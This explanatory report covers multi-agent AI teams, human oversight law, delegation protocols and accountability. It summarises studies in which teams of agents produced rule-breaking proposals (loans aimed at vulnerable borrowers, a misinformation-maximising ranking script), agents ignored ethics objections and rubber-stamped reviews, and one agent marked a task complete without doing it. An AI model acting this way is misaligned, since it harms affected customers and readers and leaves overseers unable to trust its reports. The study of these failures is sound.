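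The same figures show that a second review by the same model has some use. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct a mistake in their own output that they could correct when somebody else presented it to them. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5 percent across models and was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. A separate agent that receives the work as someone else's may therefore catch mistakes that the first agent missed, even if it runs on the same model. It won't catch a mistake that comes from something the model doesn't know, such as the onion law that both managers of Anthropic's shop overlooked.

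### Teams that met their targets and bent the rules

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a team of agents follows its rules as well as a single agent does. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used Anthropic's models. The rules came from the company's published constitution, which describes how Claude should behave.

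In all 12 tasks, a business goal conflicted with those rules. Ten were requests to a consultancy, each based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company or person. In one, a bank wants more profit from consumer loans and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households that pay late fees and refinance. The consultancy's agents had jobs such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern. They emailed one another, and one wrote the final proposal. For comparison, a single agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and simulated the discussion on its own.

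The other two tasks were for a software team, in which a project manager gave out tickets and programmers approved one another's work:

- Build a system that recommends 50 news articles and gets as many views as possible, using data in which false stories tend to attract more views.
- Build a system that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

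The researchers ran each consulting task 15 times and each software task 50 times. Other language models graded the proposals on business value and adherence to the constitution. The researchers could count the software results directly.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business and lower on following the rules than a single agent did. Shen and colleagues scored both on a scale from 0 to 1. On the loan task, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for following the rules, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. In one run, the single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed fairer loans instead. A team proposed finding customers in low-income zip codes, offering them automatic refinancing, and keeping documents ready in case a regulator asked.

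Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned full marks for following the rules, but refusals explained only about a fifth of the difference. On the original seven-point scale, single agents were 2.92 points ahead overall and 2.27 points ahead when the researchers compared only proposals that did what the client asked.

Human raters also scored teams lower than single agents. The researchers paid people to rate 74 proposals without knowing which came from a team, and asked them to judge what would happen if a company carried each one out. Converted to the graders' scale, the ratings averaged 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents. The graders' own averages for those proposals were somewhat further apart, at 0.42 and 0.85. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were not specialists in ethics or law, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact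 figures.

Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, with different roles and contacts. The number of agents instructed to ignore ethics affected the consultancies' proposals, while team structure made little difference. Adding even a few of these agents to an otherwise well-behaved team made its proposals less ethical without a proportional gain for the client.

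### How the rules got lost

Shen and colleagues read through the teams' work and found two main causes. One was that dividing a task among agents separated the work from the rules that applied to it. For example, an agent assigned to prepare financial projections did so without being responsible for whether the loans were fair. Agents with broad roles did raise concerns, and a single agent handling the whole request nearly always did.

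In one run of the news task, the team's documentation gave minimizing misinformation as a goal. A different agent wrote the ranking program, which calculated each article's priority as

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence.

The program therefore put the most misleading articles first. The single agent's version reduced an article's score as its risk of misinformation rose. The task set a limit of 5 percent misinformation and a target of five million views, and neither met either:

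| | Misinformation in the top 50 | Views |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 20% | 2.7 million |
| Team | 88% | 4.1 million |

This may have been a programming error rather than a decision to put views before accuracy. The result for readers would be the same either way, and a reviewer who counted the false stories in the output would have found the problem at once.

The other cause was that objections and reviews had no effect. In the consultancy, agents busy with their own tasks ignored emails about ethics and then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. Others added a cautious sentence to a bad plan instead of rejecting it. In the software team, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the ticket. One reviewer had built a balanced ranking method itself but still approved a colleague's script that maximized misinformation.

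Claude is not the only model that reviews this way. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 research papers and had two other language models review them. The models found 12.1 percent of the errors. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the content nearly doubled the detection rate, to 22.2 percent, but still left about 78 percent of the errors undetected.

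The two failures in Shen and colleagues' teams need different fixes. The agents who objected in the consultancy had noticed the problem, but they had no power to stop the proposal. The reviewers in the software team could reject a ticket but didn't look for reasons to. A compliance agent would need the power to block work and an instruction to check the finished work against the original rule. The project manager should pass that rule on with every part of the task.

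It is uncertain whether that would be enough. Shen and colleagues state in their introduction that simple review-based remedies did not close the gap. The appendices do not describe those experiments, so it is unclear whether the reviewers could block anything. They leave monitoring agents and organization-wide rules to future research.

### Models without the gap

The results depend heavily on the model. When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, most of the difference disappeared in two of the three settings. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's.

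| Setting | Rules, Opus 4.1 | Rules, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, teams of the newer model followed the rules almost as well as a single agent. They also lost almost all of their business advantage, so a client would have little reason to pay for a team. In the news task, Opus 4.5 followed the rules better both alone and in a team, but the gap between single agents and teams stayed the same. Teams still produced a few very bad proposals in two of the consulting tasks, one on an auto plant and one on an election.

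Claude Sonnet 4 showed a gap similar to Opus 4.1's, but the two OpenAI models mostly showed none, which is only partly reassuring. GPT-4.1 scored low on the rules both alone and in a team, which left little room for a team to do worse. GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so they barely worked as a team. OpenAI also didn't train its models on Anthropic's constitution. When the researchers graded them against OpenAI's own published rules instead, a gap appeared in only some tasks.

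The experiments show that a good result for one agent doesn't guarantee a good result for a team of the same agents. Concluding that teams of agents generally break rules would be too strong. All five models date from 2025, and the researchers designed the tasks so that profit and the rules would conflict, which seldom happens in an ordinary purchase.

### Where the law wants a person

Most of these checks are a firm's own choice. For some decisions, governments require or recommend that people stay involved.

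Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026, but firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Under the framework, firms start by assessing and limiting the risks. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a May update added practices and case studies on systems with several agents, agents from outside suppliers, and *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

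The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to uses it classes as high-risk. These include systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, and systems that evaluate workers or help decide whom to promote or dismiss. An agent would probably fall under this definition if it assigned complaints to whoever had been fastest with angry customers, but probably not if it assigned them to whoever had the shortest queue.

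For high-risk systems, two articles matter most here:

- Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it.
- Article 26 covers the firm that uses the system. It must give the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell workers before it uses such a system on them.

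The EU has postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for the workplace uses above, and until August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

California has a narrower law, the "No Robo Bosses Act", that will apply sooner. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on one, a person has to corroborate the decision, using the data behind the system's output or other evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. The law doesn't define "primarily", so courts will probably have to decide what it means.

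The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system. The state's labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*.

Unlike the EU's act, the California law doesn't cover task allocation. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that an earlier bill, vetoed by Newsom in 2025, would also have applied to job assignments, hiring and evaluations. An agent in California may therefore decide who gets the difficult customers, but a person has to be involved if someone loses their job over the resulting complaints.

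A second agent can't fill that role. If one agent recommends a dismissal and another reviews the file and agrees, the employer has still relied solely on software, even if the two run on different models. The law requires corroborating evidence, so a manager who clicks "approve" without opening the file probably wouldn't satisfy it either.

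## Who is responsible when agents share the work?

When several agents and people share a piece of work, it can be hard to say who is responsible, partly because "responsible" has three meanings. Suppose an office manager wants to end the firm's cleaning contract, which renews for another year at €24,000 unless the supplier gets notice by September 30.

| Meaning | What it involves | Who it is here |
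| --- | --- | --- |
| Having the task | Doing the work or making sure someone does it | The agent that is supposed to send the notice |
| Being answerable | Explaining the result and putting it right | The office manager, or whoever is in charge of the agent |
| Being liable in law | Paying for a loss or honouring a contract | The firm |

An agent can be assigned a task, and its records can afterwards provide much of the explanation of what happened. But it has no money to pay for a loss, so legal liability falls on people and companies.

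### Settling who has the task

Agents can settle who has a task with a short exchange of messages:

1. *Request:* one agent asks another to do a specific thing by a specific time.
2. *Acceptance or refusal:* the other agent answers yes or no. Until it accepts, the task stays with the agent that asked.
3. *Report:* the agent that accepted sends evidence that it has finished, or explains that it can't finish.
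4. *Release:* the agent that asked checks the result and ends the commitment. It can also do this earlier if it no longer needs the work.

An agent's agreement to do a task means little if the agent never refuses one. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that language models' tendency to please and follow instructions may make them reluctant to challenge or reject a request. A firm could test for this by sending an agent a few tasks it doesn't have the access to complete.

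Suppose that on September 15 the agent that reviews contracts writes to the purchasing agent: "The cleaning contract renews unless the supplier gets notice by September 30. The office manager wants to end it." The purchasing agent replies, "Thanks, noted."

| | What it concludes | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract agent | The purchasing agent deals with suppliers and will send the notice | Closes its task |
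| Purchasing agent | The contract agent handles notices and was only keeping it informed | Plans no cleaning orders for October |

Nobody sends the notice, so the firm pays for another year. Neither agent misread anything, but the contract agent never made a request, so the purchasing agent had none to accept.

The contract agent could have prevented this by asking the purchasing agent, "Will you send the notice by September 22, yes or no?" A "yes" would have transferred the task, and a "no" would have left it with the contract agent. The firm's software can also treat any reply other than a clear acceptance as a refusal, so that "noted" doesn't close the task.

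An agent can clearly accept a request and still not do the work. In MiniCorp, one agent marked a request complete without pausing any listings. The contract agent should therefore keep its own task open until the supplier confirms.

### What an agent owes when it can't finish

Suppose the purchasing agent does accept, but discovers on September 20 that the contract requires a registered letter, which it can't send. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's 1991 theory of teamwork explains what the purchasing agent owes the other agent. In this theory, a team is *jointly committed* to a goal if its members all know that they share the goal and that they will keep it until they all know that it is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant.

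One member usually finds this out before the others. It may then stop working towards the goal, but it takes on a new goal of making sure the rest of the team knows. A purchasing agent that gave up without telling the others would break the joint commitment, even if it was right that it couldn't send the letter.

Nicholas Jennings's model of *joint responsibility* extends the commitment from the goal to the plan as well. The purchasing agent has found that the plan fails, but the goal is still within reach because a person can post the letter. The agent should report both facts. If it reported only that it had failed, the contract agent might conclude that the contract could no longer be ended.

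Milind Tambe, later one of the Electric Elves researchers, turned these ideas into a working system called STEAM in 1997. He tested it partly with simulated helicopter pilots, who might otherwise wait for a scout that had crashed. STEAM also weighs the value of each message. In simplified form, an agent should speak up if

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that its teammates don't already know, *L* the loss if they act without knowing, and *c* the cost of the message. For a pilot, *c* can be high because a radio message may reveal the helicopter's position to the enemy. For the purchasing agent, even a 1 percent chance that the contract agent doesn't know is worth €240, far more than a message between two pieces of software costs.

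The purchasing agent should also pass on its draft of the notice, so that whoever takes over doesn't have to start again. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents save their partial work in a standard form for this purpose. They also point out that agents could hand a task back and forth if none of them is well suited to it, and suggest a waiting period or a rising fee to discourage this. A simpler rule for the notice would be to send the task to a person after the second hand-off.

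### Accountability along a chain

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, deals with longer chains of delegation. It defines delegation as passing on responsibility and accountability for a task as well as authority. Under its principle of *contract-first decomposition*, an agent should delegate a task only if someone can check the outcome precisely, and should otherwise split it into parts until that is possible. "End the cleaning contract on good terms" is too vague to delegate under this principle, but an agent could delegate "get a dated confirmation that the contract ends on September 30".

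Suppose the contract agent delegates the notice to the purchasing agent, which has a third agent translate it into the supplier's language. Tomašev and colleagues would have the results come back like this:

1. The purchasing agent checks the translation and signs a record of its check.
2. It sends the notice, then gives the contract agent the supplier's confirmation and the signed record.
3. The contract agent checks the confirmation and verifies that the purchasing agent checked the translation.

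The contract agent never examines the translation. If the translation contains the wrong date, the purchasing agent is accountable for the whole task, even if the translator made the error.

The signature proves who claimed to have made the check, but not that the check was sound. Reviewers who defer to their colleagues, like those in the software team that Shen et al. studied, would sign too. If a chain has four signed checks, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of being sound, the chance that all four are sound is about 81 percent.

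The paper lists four ways to verify an outcome:

| Method | What it could do for the notice |
| --- | --- |
| The delegating agent inspects the result | Confirm that the supplier accepted the right end date |
| A trusted third party inspects it | Have a translator review the wording |
| A cryptographic proof | Show that a certain program ran correctly, but not that its translation was good |
| Several agents judge it, with a reward for those in the majority | Catch an error, unless most of the agents make the same one |

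Tomašev and colleagues also want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom, and they want permissions to narrow at each step, as happened with the agent that charted Nadia's invoices. For long chains of delegation they propose *liability firebreaks*, points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person to renew its authority.

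Accepting liability makes sense between firms, because the company behind the agent can pay. It achieves very little within one firm, because if the purchasing agent is liable to the contract agent, the firm owes the money to itself. The deposits that the paper proposes agents pay before starting work have the same problem. The only useful firebreak for a firm's own agents is therefore to stop and ask.

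This scheme is a proposal, and the paper reports no experiments. Some of its parts already exist, such as the narrower credentials, but the paper provides no evidence that the whole scheme prevents failures or is worth the overhead. It also suggests additions to existing protocols. Agent2Agent, for example, lets the requesting agent accept a task marked "completed" without any check, so that agent could state in advance what evidence it will require. The researchers describe these additions as illustrations and concede that for short, low-risk tasks, the overhead could exceed the value of the work.

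### Tracing a failure to one agent

When a shared task fails, the firm will want to know which agent caused it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could identify that agent. The researchers collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and three experts identified the agent and the step at fault in each. This took the experts about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their initial answers.

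The researchers call a mistake *decisive* if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they blame the earliest. They gave the records to GPT-4o with three sets of instructions. The table averages GPT-4o's results over two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
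| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read step by step and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choose the half that contains the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Even the best method was barely better than chance at finding the step. On the longest records, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

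The three methods were more useful for finding patterns. In the one system with enough failures to compare, all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most. A firm could use such a tool to decide which agent to improve first, but shouldn't rely on it to assign blame for a particular loss.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer methods do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a method that follows how an error spreads, and reports the best accuracy for steps on Zhang and colleagues' records. But every method it compared was still markedly worse at naming the step than at naming the agent. Scoring accounts for part of this gap. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a method that picks the wrong step still gets credit for the agent if the same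 agent was acting at both that step and the correct one.

A larger collection, Who&When Pro, avoids the experts' uncertainty by creating failures on purpose. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection's makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, which produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. But inserted errors may be easier to find than a misunderstanding that two agents produced together. *DeFA* (2026) reports that some failures in the collection still have more than one acceptable answer.

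In the case of the unsent notice, for example, the firm would have saved €24,000 if the contract agent had made a clear request, or if the purchasing agent had replied that it wasn't going to send anything. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the contract agent is to blame because its vague message came first, but that rule is a convention for settling ties and does little to establish fault. The log also has no entry for the unsent notice.

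Explicit commitments would make this kind of failure much easier to trace. If the log showed that the purchasing agent had accepted the task on September 15 and never reported back, the firm could look up who had the task instead of asking a language model to infer it.

### Why the firm answers for its agents

In law, an agent is a person who can create legal relations between the party they act for, called the *principal*, and others. A company can be an agent because the law treats it as a person. No AI system has that status (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*), so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The firm can't pass the blame to its software, because the law can't hold the software responsible.

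In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information given by its website's chatbot. The chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after he had travelled. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this argument remarkable and rejected it.

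The case is a clear example but a weak precedent, because a Canadian small-claims tribunal decided it and it concerned misleading information rather than a contract that an agent had signed. Blycha and colleagues also cite *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), in which a Singapore court held a company to the consequences of automated trades that no one had specifically authorized or foreseen.

Whether a contract made by an agent binds the firm usually depends on the agent's authority. *Actual authority* is what the principal has granted, expressly or by implication. *Apparent authority*, also called ostensible authority, arises when the principal's words or conduct lead someone else to believe that the agent has authority, and that person reasonably relies on that belief. Suppose a human buyer may spend up to €3,000, but for a year the firm has paid for everything he ordered from one supplier. He then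 orders chairs for €9,000. If the supplier had no reason to suspect a limit, the firm probably has to pay.

If an AI agent placed the order, a court might extend the rule to the agent, or might treat the order as the firm's own, sent through its software. The supplier would probably win either way, but the law isn't settled. Blycha and colleagues quote Anthropic's stock-market filing, in which the company warns investors that it is unclear when an AI agent's actions bind the firm that uses it. A spending limit that exists only in the firm's policy therefore gives the firm little protection against suppliers. The firm should tell suppliers about the limit or have its systems block larger orders.

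### Sub-agents and withdrawn authority

A human agent generally may not hand their authority to someone else unless the principal has agreed, expressly or by implication. The rule protects the principal's choice of whose judgment to rely on, so it doesn't cover purely mechanical acts. A buyer can have an assistant post an order, but needs the principal's permission to let the assistant choose the supplier.

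The rule doesn't apply directly to AI agents because they aren't agents in law. Blycha and colleagues argue that the reason for it may apply even more strongly to them, since an AI agent can create sub-agents faster than anyone could review them. In their proposed *Autonomy Under Law Architecture*, the firm states in advance whether an agent may create sub-agents, how many, and for what. Each sub-agent has to be registered before it acts, and its credential is derived from its creator's and can't grant more authority. Software checks each action against these terms before it happens.

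Revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but its apparent authority can continue until the other party learns of the change. In *Drew v. Nunn* (1879), an English court held a man liable for goods his wife had bought on his credit. He had earlier presented her as authorized, and the trader didn't know that his insanity had since ended her authority.

Suppose the firm revokes its purchasing agent's authority at 10:00. Under the proposal, the revocation cancels the credentials of all the agent's sub-agents and is sent to suppliers' systems, which then refuse further orders. A supplier whose system does not receive the message can still accept an order until the credential expires. If credentials last an hour, that risk ends by 11:00. The firm's contract with the supplier can state that such a message counts as notice and specify who bears any loss between revocation and expiry.

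A supplier outside the scheme, which just reads emails from a familiar address, gets no such message, so the firm itself has to tell the supplier. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that whether an entry in a public register would count as notice to outsiders depends on legislation. The design is their own, and simulations to test it are under way, but they had no results to report by November 2026.

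### Should a named person answer for every agent?

There is a strong case for naming one person as responsible. When an agent starts sending wrong orders, someone needs the authority to stop it, and everyone else needs to know whom to call. If responsibility sits with a shared mailbox or a committee, each person can easily assume that someone else has acted, as the two agents did with the notice. Company law is similar, since a company acts only through people, and some of them can be personally liable.

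However, the named person may have very little control. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and its supervisor has an hour to check them at 30 seconds each, the supervisor can check only 120, or 6 percent. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a *moral crumple zone*, in which people are put into a process mainly to absorb the blame for results they can't control. They add that people who no longer do the routine work may lose the skill to step in when something goes wrong.

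Blycha and colleagues propose that the person decide in advance. Someone who sets the prices at which software may buy and sell shares can fairly be held responsible for the trades, even without watching any of them. The same can be true of a supervisor who sets a purchasing agent's spending limits and approved suppliers. But rules written in advance leave things out. An agent could keep to its price ceiling and list of approved customers while misleading those customers about the price, a possibility the person who wrote the rules may never have considered.

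It makes sense to name a person responsible for each agent, but to hold that person answerable only for what they can control, such as setting the agent's limits, checking a sample of its work, and responding to warnings. The person needs the authority to stop the agent, access to its log, and few enough agents to supervise properly. Naming someone doesn't normally transfer the firm's legal liability to that person, and the firm shouldn't act as if it does.

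Zhang and colleagues' test for a decisive mistake also works for people. The firm can ask whether the office manager could have prevented the renewal with the information and powers they had. If the system showed the notice as overdue and the manager ignored it, the firm should hold them responsible. If the system showed the task as closed, the manager had no reason to look, and the person who let "noted" close a task is more responsible.
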